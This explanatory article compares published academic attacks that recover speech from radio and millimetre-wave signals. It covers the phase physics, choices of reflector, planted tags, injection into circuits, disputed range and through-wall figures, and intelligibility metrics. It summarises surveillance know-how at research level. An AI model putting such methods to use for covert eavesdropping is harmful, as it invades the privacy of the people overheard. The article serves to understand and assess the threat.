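# Eavesdropping on speech with millimetre-wave and other radio signals: how published attacks compare on range, walls, training data and intelligibility

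## How can a radio signal pick up speech?

Radio eavesdropping recovers spoken words from the way sound disturbs a radio signal, usually by vibrating a surface that reflects it. Sound is a pressure wave in air. Its source vibrates, whether that is a loudspeaker cone or a person's throat, and so do objects the wave hits, such as a paper bag on a table. Radar detects this movement rather than the air pressure a microphone picks up, so it can work in places the sound doesn't reach. Since the mid-2010s, university researchers have built many such systems, mostly to show that the privacy risk exists. Many recent ones use millimetre-wave (mmWave) radar, which has a wavelength of a few millimetres and is already used in cars to sense the road. The systems differ widely in their range, the barriers they worked through, how much data the attacker had to collect beforehand and how much of the speech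 people could understand.

Most of the concern is about rooms that people expect to be soundproof. Radio waves can pass through some soundproofing materials, though the amount of signal lost varies widely by material.

### From sound to phase

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks What from Afar*, treat a thin object such as a bag or a calendar as an elastic membrane. The force on it is the sound pressure times the exposed area. For a single tone, the size of the resulting movement is

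d = P·S / ( m · √( (ω₀² − ω²)² + (ωB/m)² ) )

where P is the pressure, S the area, m the mass of the membrane per unit length, B its damping, ω the frequency of the tone and ω₀ the frequency at which the membrane naturally vibrates. Movement is proportional to pressure, and in open air pressure falls roughly in proportion to distance, so an object twice as far from the talker moves about half as much. Frequency matters more. Well above ω₀ the denominator grows with the square of the frequency, and a tone an octave higher then moves the surface only about a quarter as far. A real bag or box has several natural frequencies, which this simple model ignores, but the general decline towards high frequencies turns up in measurements too.

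The movements are very small. *Acoustic Eavesdropping through Wireless Vibrometry* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2015) says a loudspeaker's surface vibrates by less than a millimetre. *mmSpy* (Basak and Gowda), a study of phone calls, gives about 7 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) for a phone's earpiece. *mmEcho* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives a few micrometres for objects that are only in the same room as the sound. A human hair is very roughly 70 micrometres thick.

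No ordinary radar distance reading comes near this. Basak and Gowda calculate that their radar could at best separate objects 3.75 centimetres apart. That is good enough to tell a phone from the wall behind it, and useless for following the phone's vibration. For the vibration, researchers turn to the phase of the reflected wave, meaning the point it has reached in its cycle on arrival. If a surface moves away from the radar by a distance d, the wave travels d further on the way out and d further on the way back. Every extra wavelength of travel adds one full turn of phase, or 2π radians, which gives

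phase change = 4π × displacement ÷ wavelength

Only movement along the line between radar and surface counts; sideways movement leaves the path length almost unchanged.

At 77 GHz, a common frequency for mmWave radar, the wavelength is about 3.9 millimetres. A movement of 1 micrometre therefore shifts the phase by about 0.0032 radians, or 0.18 degrees. At 915 MHz, which some radio tags use, the wavelength is about 33 centimetres, and the same movement produces a shift about 84 times smaller.

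| Radio frequency | Wavelength | Phase shift for 1 micrometre of movement |
|---|---|---|
| 77 GHz | 3.9 mm | 0.18° |
| 60 GHz | 5.0 mm | 0.14° |
| 2.4 GHz (Wi-Fi) | 12.5 cm | 0.006° |
| 915 MHz | 33 cm | 0.002° |

A radar's noise determines whether it can detect a phase shift of 0.18 degrees. Basak and Gowda take 0.057 degrees as typical phase noise, about a third of the shift caused by one micrometre of movement. mmWave radar can therefore detect these vibrations, but only by a small margin, and anything that weakens the echo reduces it.

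Longer wavelengths can give clearer sound because they lose less energy on the way. When Wei and colleagues compared Wi-Fi frequencies with a television band below 1 GHz, the lower band was clearer by roughly 7 to 9 decibels. Their method could also use the strength of the received signal, which the phase relation doesn't describe. But if an attacker relies on phase and the reflector moves by only a few micrometres, the short-wavelength advantage shown in the table is hard to match by other means.

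### Why the high frequencies go missing

A radar measures a surface's movement in a series of separate readings, and it needs at least two per cycle to capture a tone. This is the sampling theorem, which also governs digital audio. The radar that Hu and colleagues used took 10,000 readings a second, so it could represent audio frequencies only up to 5,000 Hz. Software can only guess at the sound above such a limit from the sound below it.

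In practice, the surface usually stops responding to high frequencies before the radar's sampling rate becomes the limit. Hu and colleagues played a rising tone at several everyday materials and found that the response stopped between about 2.5 and 4 kHz, depending on the material. The membrane formula predicts this decline, and two other effects add to it. High frequencies fade faster in air, and the radar's own noise masks the faint high-frequency movement that remains. In their recordings from room objects, Wang, Zhou and colleagues found most of the speech energy between 50 Hz and 1 kHz, with noise dominating above that. Basak and Gowda treated everything above 2 kHz as mostly noise.

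How much intelligibility the eavesdropper loses depends on which frequencies carry the information in speech. The pitch of an adult voice lies between about 85 and 255 Hz. Pitch carries intonation and some information about who is speaking. It also distinguishes words in tonal languages such as Mandarin, but rarely in English. Vowels differ in the resonances of the mouth and throat, most of which are below about 3 kHz. Many of the cues to consonants are in the same region, though hissing sounds such as "s" and "f" have much of their energy higher up. Hu and colleagues put the important band at 300 Hz to 3.4 kHz, the same range that a traditional telephone line carries. Telephone speech is easy to follow, although callers sometimes have to spell out names because "s" and "f" sound alike. A radar that captured everything up to 4 kHz would therefore lose little. One that stops at 1 kHz keeps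 the rhythm, the pitch and part of the vowels, but loses much of what tells similar words apart.

Papers differ on the frequency range of speech. Wei and colleagues wrote that human speech typically falls below 500 Hz. Much of its energy does, but intelligibility depends heavily on higher frequencies. The simplification did little harm to their experiment, because their listeners only had to tell ten digits apart.

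### What the signal bounces off

The reflector is the surface the radar measures, and the source is the person or device making the sound. Sometimes they are the same thing. The choice of reflector largely determines how strong the vibration is and whose words it contains.

A loudspeaker is the easiest case because its vibration is comparatively strong and steady, as *RadarVox* (2026), a paper on separating overlapping voices, points out. The radio signal picks up the sound being played, such as a recording or the remote voices on a conference call. It does not pick up people in the room unless their voices also shake the loudspeaker.

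The throat gives direct access to a live speaker but is harder to use, because its vibration is weak and the radar has to separate it from the body's other movements. The phase shift is proportional to displacement, so a head movement of one millimetre shifts the phase a thousand times as much as a vibration of one micrometre. Better hardware wouldn't recover all of the speech either. The vocal folds vibrate before the tongue and lips have shaped the sound, so part of the articulation is missing from the throat's movement, as *RadarVox* also notes. The vocal folds don't vibrate at all for an "s" or an "f".

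When a phone is held to the ear, its earpiece slightly shakes the handset, and Basak and Gowda measured this vibration from the back of the phone. The sound was too faint for a microphone beside the radar to pick up. Like a loudspeaker, an earpiece carries only the remote caller's half of the conversation. Headphones are a similar target, and in *EchoLLM*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied the bone-conduction type, which must vibrate to pass sound through the bones of the wearer's skull.

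Room objects are in principle the most troubling reflectors, because any voice in the room can move them, whether live or played through a loudspeaker. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Leakage via Speech-induced Vibrations on Room Objects*, and Hu and colleagues both used room objects as reflectors. The signal is weaker, though, because the sound has to cross the air before it moves the object. If two people talk at once, their voices mix in the same vibration.

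All of these attacks use things that are already there, while others need a device that the attacker plants beforehand. *TagMic* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2020) attached a battery-free radio tag, of the kind shops use to track stock, to an object near the source. *mmPhone* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) used a film made of piezoelectric material, which links mechanical pressure to voltage. The film's effect on mmWave signals changes with the sound. *RadEar* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) went further from the basic principle. A small sensor in its tag turns sound into a voltage, which shifts the frequency of the tag's radio reply. The tag works at around 915 MHz, where measuring a surface's movement from the signal's phase would be very insensitive, but *RadEar* takes no such measurement. Its attacker has no access to the room "beyond the initial placement of the tag", which is a large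 exception.

### Leakage from circuits is a different attack

Another family of attacks picks up the weak electromagnetic fields that electronic circuits give off, rather than measuring vibration. Spies and security researchers have tried for decades to recover data from these fields. Speech is hard to recover this way because audio signals inside a device run at 20 Hz to 20 kHz, while the wires and circuit tracks that act as accidental antennas only radiate well at millions of hertz or more. Yan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Injected and Leaked*, searched from 0 to 2 GHz around four common types of component and detected no trace of the low-frequency signals inside them.

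They got round this by sending a radio wave into the device. An amplifier is never perfectly linear, and its output includes a small term proportional to the square of its input. If the input is the sum of an audio voltage a and a stray radio voltage c, the square contains the product 2ac. That product is a copy of the audio carried by the radio wave, at a frequency that the wiring does radiate. Yan and colleagues used this method to recover intelligible headphone audio from up to 30 metres away. That distance shouldn't be compared with the vibration results, because it doesn't measure how far away a radar can detect a vibrating surface.

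Emissive vibrometry, as Wei and colleagues call it, is a borderline case. The eavesdropper transmits nothing and receives the Wi-Fi signals that a phone is already sending. The phone's loudspeaker shakes its antenna, so the strength of the signal varies slightly with the sound. The radio wave starts at the target instead of bouncing off it, but this still belongs with the vibration attacks because movement reveals the speech.

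### Closed and open vocabulary

A closed-vocabulary system picks each word from a fixed list, such as the ten digits. An open-vocabulary system tries to recover any speech, usually by rebuilding the sound and leaving a listener or a speech recogniser (software that turns audio into text) to work out the words. Scores on the two tasks shouldn't be compared directly because the second is much harder. Random guessing gets one digit in ten right, but almost nothing right in free conversation.

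Basak and Gowda report 83% accuracy on digits and keywords at one foot (0.3 metres), falling to 44% at six feet (1.8 metres). Even 44% accuracy could matter to someone reading out a card number, because the attacker already knows to expect digits. But we can learn little from these results about whether the same radar could be used to follow a discussion. Closed systems can also mislead because they always output a real word from their list, so the output looks clean even when the signal contained almost no information.

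Much of the later work aims to recover speech without a fixed vocabulary. Hu, Li and colleagues, in *Towards Unconstrained Vocabulary Eavesdropping with mmWave Radar using GAN*, criticise earlier classifiers for recognising only a limited set of words, and use a generative neural network to reconstruct the speech. The same group's *mmEcho* reconstructs it with signal processing alone. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *We Can Hear You with mmWave Radar! An End-to-End Eavesdropping System*, reconstruct speech played through a loudspeaker, including speakers and sentences absent from the training data. *mmWave-Whisper* (2024) transcribes speech from phone vibrations, using a speech recogniser adapted to the narrow range of frequencies that the radar captures.

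The label can describe what the system can do or only what the researchers tested. The method of Wei and colleagues produced sound, which could in principle have carried any words, but they asked listeners to transcribe only digits, so their result does not show how well the method would work for sentences.

### From the Great Seal bug to millimetre waves

The idea is older than any of these papers. On 4 August 1945 the Soviet Union gave the American ambassador, W. Averell Harriman, a carving of the Great Seal of the United States with a listening device inside. The device had no battery and worked only when someone outside aimed a radio signal of the right frequency at it. Sound moved a thin membrane connected to a small antenna, which altered the signal that came back. It was a planted device in the sense used here, and the *RadEar* tag clearly derives from it.

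Academic work in this area began with WiHear, a Wi-Fi system that Wang, Zou and colleagues presented in 2014 in *We Can Hear You with Wi-Fi!* (journal version 2016). WiHear used radio signals to read lips and didn't measure sound. It tracked mouth movements, which repeat about two to five times a second, far below any audible frequency. Its vocabulary was 33 words, and the researchers trained and tested it separately for each of four people, who had to keep otherwise still. Under those conditions, its accuracy averaged 91% on sentences of up to six words. With a wall in the way, accuracy fell to 26%, or 32% with three receivers. The researchers cite an estimate that lip reading from the jaw and tongue can distinguish only 30 to 40% of English vocabulary, so this approach was unlikely to lead to recognising open conversation.

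A year later Wei and colleagues measured vibration instead. An earlier paper, which they cite, had recovered sound with microwaves along a clear line of sight, and they added a serious test through walls. A loudspeaker played random digits in a conference room with drywall on all sides, the radio equipment stood outside, and six people wrote down what they heard in the recovered sound. The listeners got nearly all the digits right at distances under one metre and more than 80% at up to four metres. With a phone microphone in the same spot outside, accuracy was about 50% at under two metres, and the microphone picked up nothing beyond that.

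The emissive version did better still, with almost 100% at under three metres, provided the phone was uploading a file. During a Skype call the phone sent fewer than 200 Wi-Fi packets a second. Each packet gives one reading, so the sampling rule limits the audio to frequencies below 100 Hz, and Wei and colleagues could recover nothing useful. They expected faster phones to overcome this limit eventually. With the reflected version, moving the antenna by three centimetres could change the quality by up to 10 decibels, because echoes from the rest of the room can reinforce or cancel the signal.

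From 2019, researchers moved to mmWave radar, where the same vibration produces a phase shift about 30 times larger than at Wi-Fi frequencies. WaveEar, an early example, recovered speech from the speaker's throat, but Hu and colleagues report that the speaker had to stay still less than two metres from the radar. Later attacks recovered speech from phone earpieces, then from objects around the room. By 2025, Wang, Zhou and colleagues were using several objects at once, comparing how strongly each one vibrated to work out which person in a meeting was speaking.

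## What do the published comparison tables say, and where do they disagree?

The most detailed of several published comparison tables is in *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people can attack or misuse radio sensing. The table lists 18 eavesdropping systems from 2014 to 2024 and labels 11 of them through-wall, meaning they worked with some barrier in the way. It gives distances for 17 of the 18, from 1 to 9 metres, with a median of 4 metres.

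Besides the survey, three papers have tables that compare their own new attack with earlier ones: *mmEcho* (Hu and colleagues), *RadEar* (Wang, Yan and colleagues) and *We Can Hear You with mmWave Radar!* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system called mmSpeech. The four tables overlap enough to check against each other, but they aren't all independent. Three of the four *mmEcho* authors also worked on the survey, and two of those three helped to build MILLIEAR and RF-Parrot, which the survey also lists.

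The table below combines the survey's 18 systems with three that it lacks. Where the *RadEar* table gives a different distance for one of the 18, that figure comes second. The survey's table has no column for planted devices, but its text shows which systems need them. The last column lists the metrics the researchers used. Word error rate (WER) is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number spoken. Mel-cepstral distortion (MCD) is a distance between the spectral shapes of the recovered and original speech. Lower is better for both. Short-time objective intelligibility (STOI) predicts how intelligible the recovered speech is, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A dash means the comparison tables give no information.

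| System | Measured from | Planted device | Distance (m) | Through-wall | Needs training data | Task and metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiHear (2014) | Mouth | No | – | Yes | Yes | Words; accuracy |
| WaveEar (2019) | Throat | No | 2 | No | Yes | Speech; WER, MCD |
| Wavesdropper (2022) | Throat | No | 5 | Yes | Yes | Words; accuracy |
| RF-Mic (2023) | Face | Yes | 2.6 | No | Yes | Words; accuracy, WER |
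| mmMIC (2023) | Lips and throat | No | 3 | No | Yes | Speech sounds; accuracy |
| Wei and colleagues (2015) | Loudspeaker, phone | No | 4 | Yes | No | Speech; accuracy |
| UWHear (2020) | Loudspeaker | No | 9 or 8 | Yes | No | Tones; – |
| Tag-Bug (2021) | Loudspeaker, objects | Yes | 4 or 2 | Yes | Yes | Words; accuracy |
| MILLIEAR (2022) | Loudspeaker | No | 5 | Yes | Yes | Speech; MCD |
| mmEavesdropper (2023) | Loudspeaker | No | 3 | Disputed | Yes | Words; accuracy |
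| mmPhone (2022) | Film | Yes | 7 or 5 | Yes | Yes | Speech; accuracy, STOI |
| mmEcho (2023) | Room objects | No | 5 | Yes | No | Speech; WER, MCD |
| VibSpeech (2024) | Room objects | No | 5 | Yes | Yes | Speech; MCD |
| mmSpy (2022) | Phone | No | 1.8 | No | Yes | Words; accuracy |
| mmEve (2022) | Phone | No | 8 | No | Yes | Speech; WER, STOI |
| mmEar (2024) | Headphones | No | 2 | No | Yes | Speech; STOI |
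| RFSpy (2024) | Headset | Yes | 4.5 or 3.5 | Yes | Yes | Speech; WER, MCD |
| RF-Parrot (2024) | Earphone wire | Yes | 1 | Yes | Yes | Speech; WER, MCD, STOI |
| *Added to the survey's list* | | | | | | |
| Shi and colleagues (2023) | Room objects | No | 11 | Yes | Yes | – |
| mmSpeech (2025) | Film | Yes | 4.5 | Yes | Yes | Speech; WER, MCD, STOI |
| RadEar (2026) | Tag | Yes | 8 (tests to 6) | Yes | Yes, unlabelled | Speech; STOI |

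The survey's distance column is misleading as a ranking of speech eavesdropping because the longest distance belongs to UWHear, which Han, Yang and colleagues note was not tested on human speech. UWHear's radar sends very short pulses spread over a wide band of frequencies to pick out several vibrating sources at once, much like the device in *Systems and Methods for Using Ultrawideband Audio Sensing Systems* (2023), a patent application. It samples sound 1,200 times a second, so it captures nothing above 600 Hz. The survey's longest distance for speech is therefore mmEve's 8 metres, for a phone with no barrier in the way.

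Of the 18 systems in the survey's table, eleven are listed as working through walls, but only mmEcho and VibSpeech are candidates for an attacker who can't enter the room and wants to follow a live conversation inside it. Tag-Bug, mmPhone, RFSpy and RF-Parrot need a planted device. Of the other seven, WiHear and Wavesdropper pick from a list of words, and UWHear recovers tones. Wei and colleagues recovered sound but asked their listeners only for digits. MILLIEAR, mmEcho and VibSpeech are all listed at 5 metres, but MILLIEAR measures a loudspeaker, so it wouldn't pick up two people talking across a desk.

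The table also doesn't show how well the attacks worked, because it lists each team's metrics without the scores. Nine of the 18 teams used accuracy, six used WER, six used MCD and four used STOI. Only the RF-Parrot team used WER, MCD and STOI together.

Readers who fill this gap from another table can end up with results that nobody measured. The survey lists mmSpy's maximum distance as 1.82 metres, and Han, Huang and colleagues list its accuracy as 83%. Together, these figures suggest 83% accuracy at 1.8 metres, but Basak and Gowda measured 44% at that distance.

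The distances haven't grown much over time. Wei and colleagues reached 4 metres in 2015, and the survey's four systems from 2024 reached 5, 4.5, 2 and 1 metres. The task has changed, though, since all four 2024 systems try to recover full speech. Han, Yang and colleagues conclude that current techniques "remain limited in terms of attack range and wall penetration".

They also suggest that the earlier word-recognition systems used fixed word lists because they captured too narrow a band of sound. That fits Wavesdropper, which by the survey's figures captures nothing above 200 Hz, and therefore little more than the pitch of a voice. It fits mmSpy and mmEavesdropper less well, because their sampling rates of 8 and 10 kHz would in theory cover the telephone band, though a high sampling rate doesn't guarantee usable sound.

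The survey is also inconsistent about VibSpeech's bandwidth. It lists a sampling rate of 8 kHz, which by the survey's own definition means audio up to 4 kHz, but its text gives the limit as 8 kHz. Either way, VibSpeech can start from a radar signal with a bandwidth of only 500 Hz, and software infers the rest.

### Conflicting distances

Thirteen systems appear in both the survey and the *RadEar* table. The two give the same distance for nine of them, if we count mmSpy's 1.82 and 1.8 metres as the same. The *RadEar* table gives a shorter distance for the other four: UWHear, Tag-Bug, mmPhone and RFSpy.

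Three of those four use a planted device. I suspect this is no coincidence, because a planted device creates two distances, one from the talker or loudspeaker to the device and another from the device to the radio receiver. The survey defines its figure as the distance from victim to receiver, but the *RadEar* table gives no definition. The choice of distance matters even in a simple case such as mmSpeech, where the film stood between the radar and a loudspeaker. In the longest test, the film was 4.5 metres from the radar and about half a metre from the loudspeaker, so the attack's range is 4.5 metres measured to the film or about 5 metres measured to the loudspeaker.

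mmPhone has a further complication. Han, Yang and colleagues cite two publications for it and Wang, Yan and colleagues cite one, so the survey's 7 metres could come from a later version of the work. A different research group also published a system called mmPhone in 2022, which makes mix-ups easy.

The one-metre difference between the ranges given for *RFSpy*, 3.5 and 4.5 metres, may matter less than it seems. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) put a battery-free radio tag on a headset and used it to sense both the speaker and the microphone, so they could recover both sides of an online conversation. They report an average WER of 17.88% and an average MCD of 6.37, including words that were not in the training data. Because these are averages, they can't be matched to either distance. The tag also had to be on the victim's headset beforehand, which a range figure doesn't show.

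Neither table identifies the test behind its figure for any of the four systems, so the figures are best treated as ranges. UWHear's range of 8 to 9 metres matters little for speech. The most important disagreement is over Tag-Bug, because one figure is double the other. With a range of 2 metres, even an attacker directly behind a wall could reach only part of an ordinary office.

Wang, Yan and colleagues list RadEar at 8 metres in their comparison table, but in the tests they describe, the speaker was at most 6 metres from the tag and the reader at most 5 metres from it. The 8 metres might be the sum of a speaker-to-tag distance and a tag-to-reader distance, but they don't explain it. STOI fell from 0.92 with the speaker half a metre from the tag to 0.25 at 6 metres, so even the tested maximum shouldn't be read as a range for intelligible speech.

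The field's maximum range depends on which systems a table includes. The survey's maximum is 9 metres, partly because it omits the system by Shi and colleagues, which the *RadEar* table lists at 11 metres through a barrier. They needed a specially built radar for this, and wrote that mmWave signals "normally do not penetrate through walls". Adding *Injected and Leaked* would raise the maximum to 30 metres, but it describes an attack on circuits, which doesn't belong in the same column.

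The *RadEar* table mixes methods in this way. It includes an attack on the fields that digital microphones give off, at 2 metres, and two attacks that use a phone's built-in accelerometer, both at 0 metres.

### Conflicting labels

The published tables disagree more often in their yes/no columns than in the distances they list. In the table below, "open vocabulary" is what the survey calls "full speech". The *RadEar* column is headed "Preset Input?", which probably means a fixed vocabulary.

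| System | Disputed label | Survey | Other tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| mmEavesdropper | Through-wall | No | mmSpeech: yes; RadEar: no |
| Tag-Bug | Open vocabulary | No | mmEcho: yes; RadEar: no |
| Wei and colleagues | Open vocabulary | Yes | mmEcho: no |
| mmEve | Open vocabulary | Yes | mmSpeech: no; RadEar: yes |
| mmPhone | Open vocabulary | Yes | RadEar: no |
| RF-Parrot | Open vocabulary | Yes | RadEar: no |

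Most of the vocabulary conflicts probably come from the difference between what a system can produce and what its researchers tested. Tag-Bug, for example, senses a loudspeaker's sound through battery-free tags on everyday objects and uses a neural network to fill in the missing frequencies. Its output is sound, so Hu and colleagues had a reason to call its vocabulary unconstrained. But its researchers measured recognition accuracy, so the survey lists it under word recognition. Wei and colleagues also produced sound and tested a short list of words, but the survey lists their system under full speech, and Hu and colleagues list it under constrained vocabulary. So neither table follows a single rule, even though the two share three authors.

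The tested vocabulary is the better guide to the threat. By that standard, "no" is right for Wei and colleagues and seems the safer label for Tag-Bug. mmEve is harder to label. Han, Huang and colleagues object that it was tested on a standard set of sentences. Those sentences are much closer to real speech than ten digits are, but they don't show how well the system handles new ones.

The tables disagree about whether mmEavesdropper works through walls. The survey and the *RadEar* table both list it with a range of 3 metres and no through-wall ability. Han, Huang and colleagues mark it as working through walls, but their text groups it with earlier methods that "often struggle to operate effectively through walls". It probably doesn't work through walls, though its researchers may have tested it with a light barrier that only Han, Huang and colleagues counted.

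A tick for sensing through barriers can stand for very different materials and results. mmSpeech has a tick for sensing through glass, acrylic and cardboard, and RadEar has one for 15 centimetres of concrete. The survey gives WiHear a tick, although it lost most of its accuracy through a wall. A cross may mean that a test failed or that there was no test. Hu and colleagues gave mmSpy and WaveEar a dash for sensing through opaque insulation, where the survey and the *RadEar* table both have a cross.

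### How authors choose their columns

Authors naturally compare their work on the points they set out to improve. Hu and colleagues compare 21 systems, including their own mmEcho, on five criteria: whether the attack avoids placing sensors near the victim, works through opaque insulation, handles an unconstrained vocabulary, does without machine learning, and copes with a moving source. Only mmEcho meets all five. The table omits distance, on which mmEcho's range of 5 metres would have been unremarkable.

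The table by Wang, Yan and colleagues has columns for whether a system needs clean reference audio for training and how well it works with movement, new users and new rooms. It has no column for whether the attacker must plant a device, which is RadEar's biggest practical weakness. In the *mmEcho* table, RadEar would get one cross for needing a planted device and another for relying on machine learning.

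They also leave out mmEcho. According to the survey, it works through barriers, recovers full speech and needs no training data, and Hu and colleagues report that it also handles moving sources. It would have come close to RadEar on most of the columns in the *RadEar* table, and it doesn't need a device planted in the room. RadEar does have one advantage that the table hides, which is that it was tested through a concrete wall that would have blocked mmWave signals completely. The table gives the same tick to a system tested behind glass.

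The mmSpeech table has a different problem, which is that its row for mmSpeech lists scores beside conditions under which the researchers did not measure them. According to the table, mmSpeech needs no victim data, recovers unseen and unconstrained speech, and works through walls. The scores in the same row are a frequency-weighted signal-to-noise ratio of 9.43 decibels, where higher is better, and an MCD of 5.18.

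The scores come from a test with no barrier, on speakers whose other recordings were in the training data. The results were 8.44 decibels and an MCD of 5.93 for new speakers, and 5.99 decibels and an MCD of 7.62 behind glass.

These differences affect the comparison with VibSpeech, the one Han, Huang and colleagues care about most. They list VibSpeech at −2.4 decibels and an MCD of 9.7 when it has no recording of the victim's voice, and mmSpeech's results for new speakers are still clearly better. When VibSpeech has a recording, its scores are 5.4 decibels and 3.9, and mmSpeech scores better on the first metric but worse on MCD. Han, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that no earlier mmWave system worked under the same conditions as theirs. They describe VibSpeech as mainly an attack on loudspeakers, whereas the survey lists it under everyday objects.

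Some newer attacks don't fit these columns. Wang, Zhou and colleagues say that earlier systems mainly use the signal from the nearest object. Their system uses signals from several objects, each at its own distance from each talker and from the radar, so a single maximum distance would describe the attack poorly. None of the four tables has a column for whether a system can tell talkers apart.

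## How is recovered speech scored?

Published scores for recovered speech measure how many words were recovered, how closely the sound matches the original, or how good it sounds to a listener. A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. Han and colleagues scored mmSpeech in all three ways, which makes it a good example.

mmSpeech takes the noisy vibration signal from a film near a loudspeaker, and a neural network turns it into a new recording, removing noise and filling in frequencies that the radar missed. During training, a second network tried to tell these recordings from real speech, which pushed the first network towards output that sounds human. The scores below are for new audiobook sentences in voices that the system already knew.

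| Measure | Original speech | Raw vibration signal | mmSpeech's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOI (higher is better) | – | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| MCD (lower is better) | – | 22.33 | 5.18 |
| Frequency-weighted signal-to-noise ratio (higher is better) | – | 2.45 dB | 9.43 dB |
| Listeners' rating out of 5 | – | – | 4.14 |
| WER, standard recogniser | 7.24% | 86.79% | 69.92% |
| Character error rate, standard recogniser | 5.21% | 65.21% | 47.71% |
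| WER, tuned recogniser | – | – | 34.20% |
| Character error rate, tuned recogniser | – | – | 18.95% |

Listeners thought mmSpeech's output sounded good, but a standard speech recogniser got about seven words in ten wrong, only modestly better than on the raw vibration signal. A recogniser tuned to mmSpeech's output got about a third wrong.

### Counting words

For closed-vocabulary systems the usual score is classification accuracy, the number of right answers divided by the number of attempts. It means little unless we also know the length of the list. Guessing gets 10% right on ten digits and about 1.8% on 57 words, so 50% accuracy is five times better than chance on the digits and 28 times better on the longer list. A simple correction is

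corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

which gives 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. By the figures that Hu and colleagues give, mmSpy averaged 61.89% on spoken digits, or 0.58 after the correction.

High accuracy on single words doesn't guarantee a correct message. If a system gets 83% of digits right and its errors are independent, it will get all sixteen digits of a card number right only about 5% of the time.

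Hu and colleagues also tested their own system, mmEcho, under mmSpy's conditions and report an average of 86.27%. That is higher than mmSpy's score, even though mmEcho's task was probably harder. mmSpy only had to choose among ten digits, whereas Google's speech recogniser, which transcribed mmEcho's audio, could have returned any word.

For open vocabulary, WER is more suitable:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words actually spoken

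Suppose someone says "They will close the Leeds office on Friday the ninth" and the recogniser returns "They will close the leased office on the fifth". It has substituted "leased" for "Leeds" and "fifth" for "ninth", and deleted "Friday". Three errors in ten words make a WER of 30%, and the eavesdropper learns that an office will close but not which one or when.

Another recogniser might return "They close their Leeds office this Friday the ninth". That transcript also has two substitutions and one deletion, so its WER is also 30%, but it still reveals all the important information. WER gives "will" and "Leeds" equal weight. Names, numbers and dates are often the words an eavesdropper wants most, but they are hard to guess from context, so a recogniser that has to rely on context is especially likely to get them wrong.

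Inserted words count as errors, so WER can exceed 100%. Some papers instead report word accuracy, which is usually 100% minus WER. *mmWave-Whisper*, the study that transcribed phone calls, reports a word accuracy of 44.74%, which corresponds to a WER of 55.26%.

Character error rate uses the same formula with letters in place of words. It gives partial credit for near misses such as "leased" for "Leeds", which may be enough for an attacker who already knows that the company has an office there. It also gives credit for letters that match by accident, because any two English sentences share a lot of letters. In one *mmWave-Whisper* example, the recogniser turned most of a remark about a birthday present into nonsense. Word accuracy for that sentence was 8.33%, but character accuracy was 46.55%.

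### Comparing the sound with the original

Several other scores compare the recovered recording with a clean copy of the original, without checking whether the words are right. A real attacker wouldn't have that clean copy.

Short-time objective intelligibility (STOI) compares how loudness rises and falls in the two recordings. The software splits each recording into 15 frequency bands and into overlapping segments of about 0.4 seconds. It matches the levels, limits the effect of very large errors, and calculates the correlation r between the two loudness curves in each band and segment. The score is the average:

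STOI = sum of r over all bands and segments ÷ (number of bands × number of segments)

A STOI of 0.80 is therefore an average correlation, not the share of words listeners will catch. Estimating that share from a STOI score takes listening tests on similar material. Even a very poor signal can score well above zero. mmSpeech's raw vibration signal scored 0.43, although the recogniser got 87% of its words wrong.

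STOI can miss errors that change words. Its highest band ends a little above 4 kHz, so a recording can lose much of the hiss of an "s" with little effect on its score. Averaging over a whole recording also hides short errors, such as confusing "Leeds" with "leased", where the difference lasts perhaps a tenth of a second.

PESQ, short for perceptual evaluation of speech quality, is a telephone-industry standard from 2001. It uses a model of hearing to estimate how much the differences between two recordings would bother a listener:

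PESQ = 4.5 − 0.1 × D − 0.0309 × A

D is the overall audible difference, and A is a second estimate that gives extra weight to sounds that weren't in the original. Added noise therefore lowers the score more than missing speech does. That makes sense for judging telephone lines, but it may give too high a score to a radar recording whose main fault is missing high frequencies. PESQ also predicts sound quality rather than intelligibility, and people can often understand speech that sounds terrible.

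In the *RadEar* experiments, Wang and colleagues report a STOI of 0.67 and a PESQ of 2.83 with the speaker 2.5 metres from the tag. They call speech recovered up to that distance "nearly indistinguishable from the original", but these scores don't support that claim. A PESQ of 2.83 is about halfway up the 1 to 4.5 scale they give, and they report no listening test or WER.

They also report SI-SDR, the scale-invariant signal-to-distortion ratio. It finds the part of the recovered waveform that is a scaled copy of the original and treats everything else as distortion:

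SI-SDR = 10 × log₁₀ (energy of the scaled copy ÷ energy of everything else)

At 0 decibels the two energies are equal, and at 10 decibels the copy has ten times as much energy. RadEar's 7.06 decibels at 2.5 metres is a ratio of about five to one.

Most speech energy is at low frequencies, so SI-SDR can stay high even when many consonants are missing. A recording that perfectly kept everything below some frequency but lost the 5% of energy above it would have an SI-SDR of 12.8 decibels, however many consonants were lost. That is slightly better than RadEar's score with the speaker one metre away. SI-SDR can also be too low, because a slight shift in timing reduces it sharply even if nobody could hear the difference.

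The frequency-weighted ratio that Han and colleagues used for mmSpeech reduces the first problem by scoring each frequency band separately in short segments. But it still measures similarity, not how many words a listener would understand.

Mel-cepstral distortion (MCD) comes from research on synthetic voices. Software describes the shape of the sound spectrum every few milliseconds with a set of numbers called mel-cepstral coefficients, and MCD measures how far apart the two sets are. Kominek, Schultz and Black (2008), in *Synthesizer Voice Quality of New Languages Calibrated with Mean Mel Cepstral Distortion*, define it as

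MCD = (10√2 ÷ ln 10) × average over time of √( Σ (cₖ − c′ₖ)² )

where cₖ and c′ₖ are the coefficients of the two recordings, k runs from 1 to 24, and the average leaves out silences. Some researchers add a further coefficient for loudness, and their results aren't directly comparable with the others.

MCD ignores pitch, so Kominek and colleagues consider it suspect for tonal languages such as Mandarin, one of the five languages on which Hu and colleagues used it. They also note that MCD takes no account of how speech changes over time, and that an overall score can't show which word went wrong.

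One of their experiments shows that MCD may rise only slightly when words are wrong. They built an English voice without a pronunciation dictionary, so it derived pronunciations from spelling and got many words wrong. Its MCD was only about 0.27 higher than that of the same voice with a dictionary.

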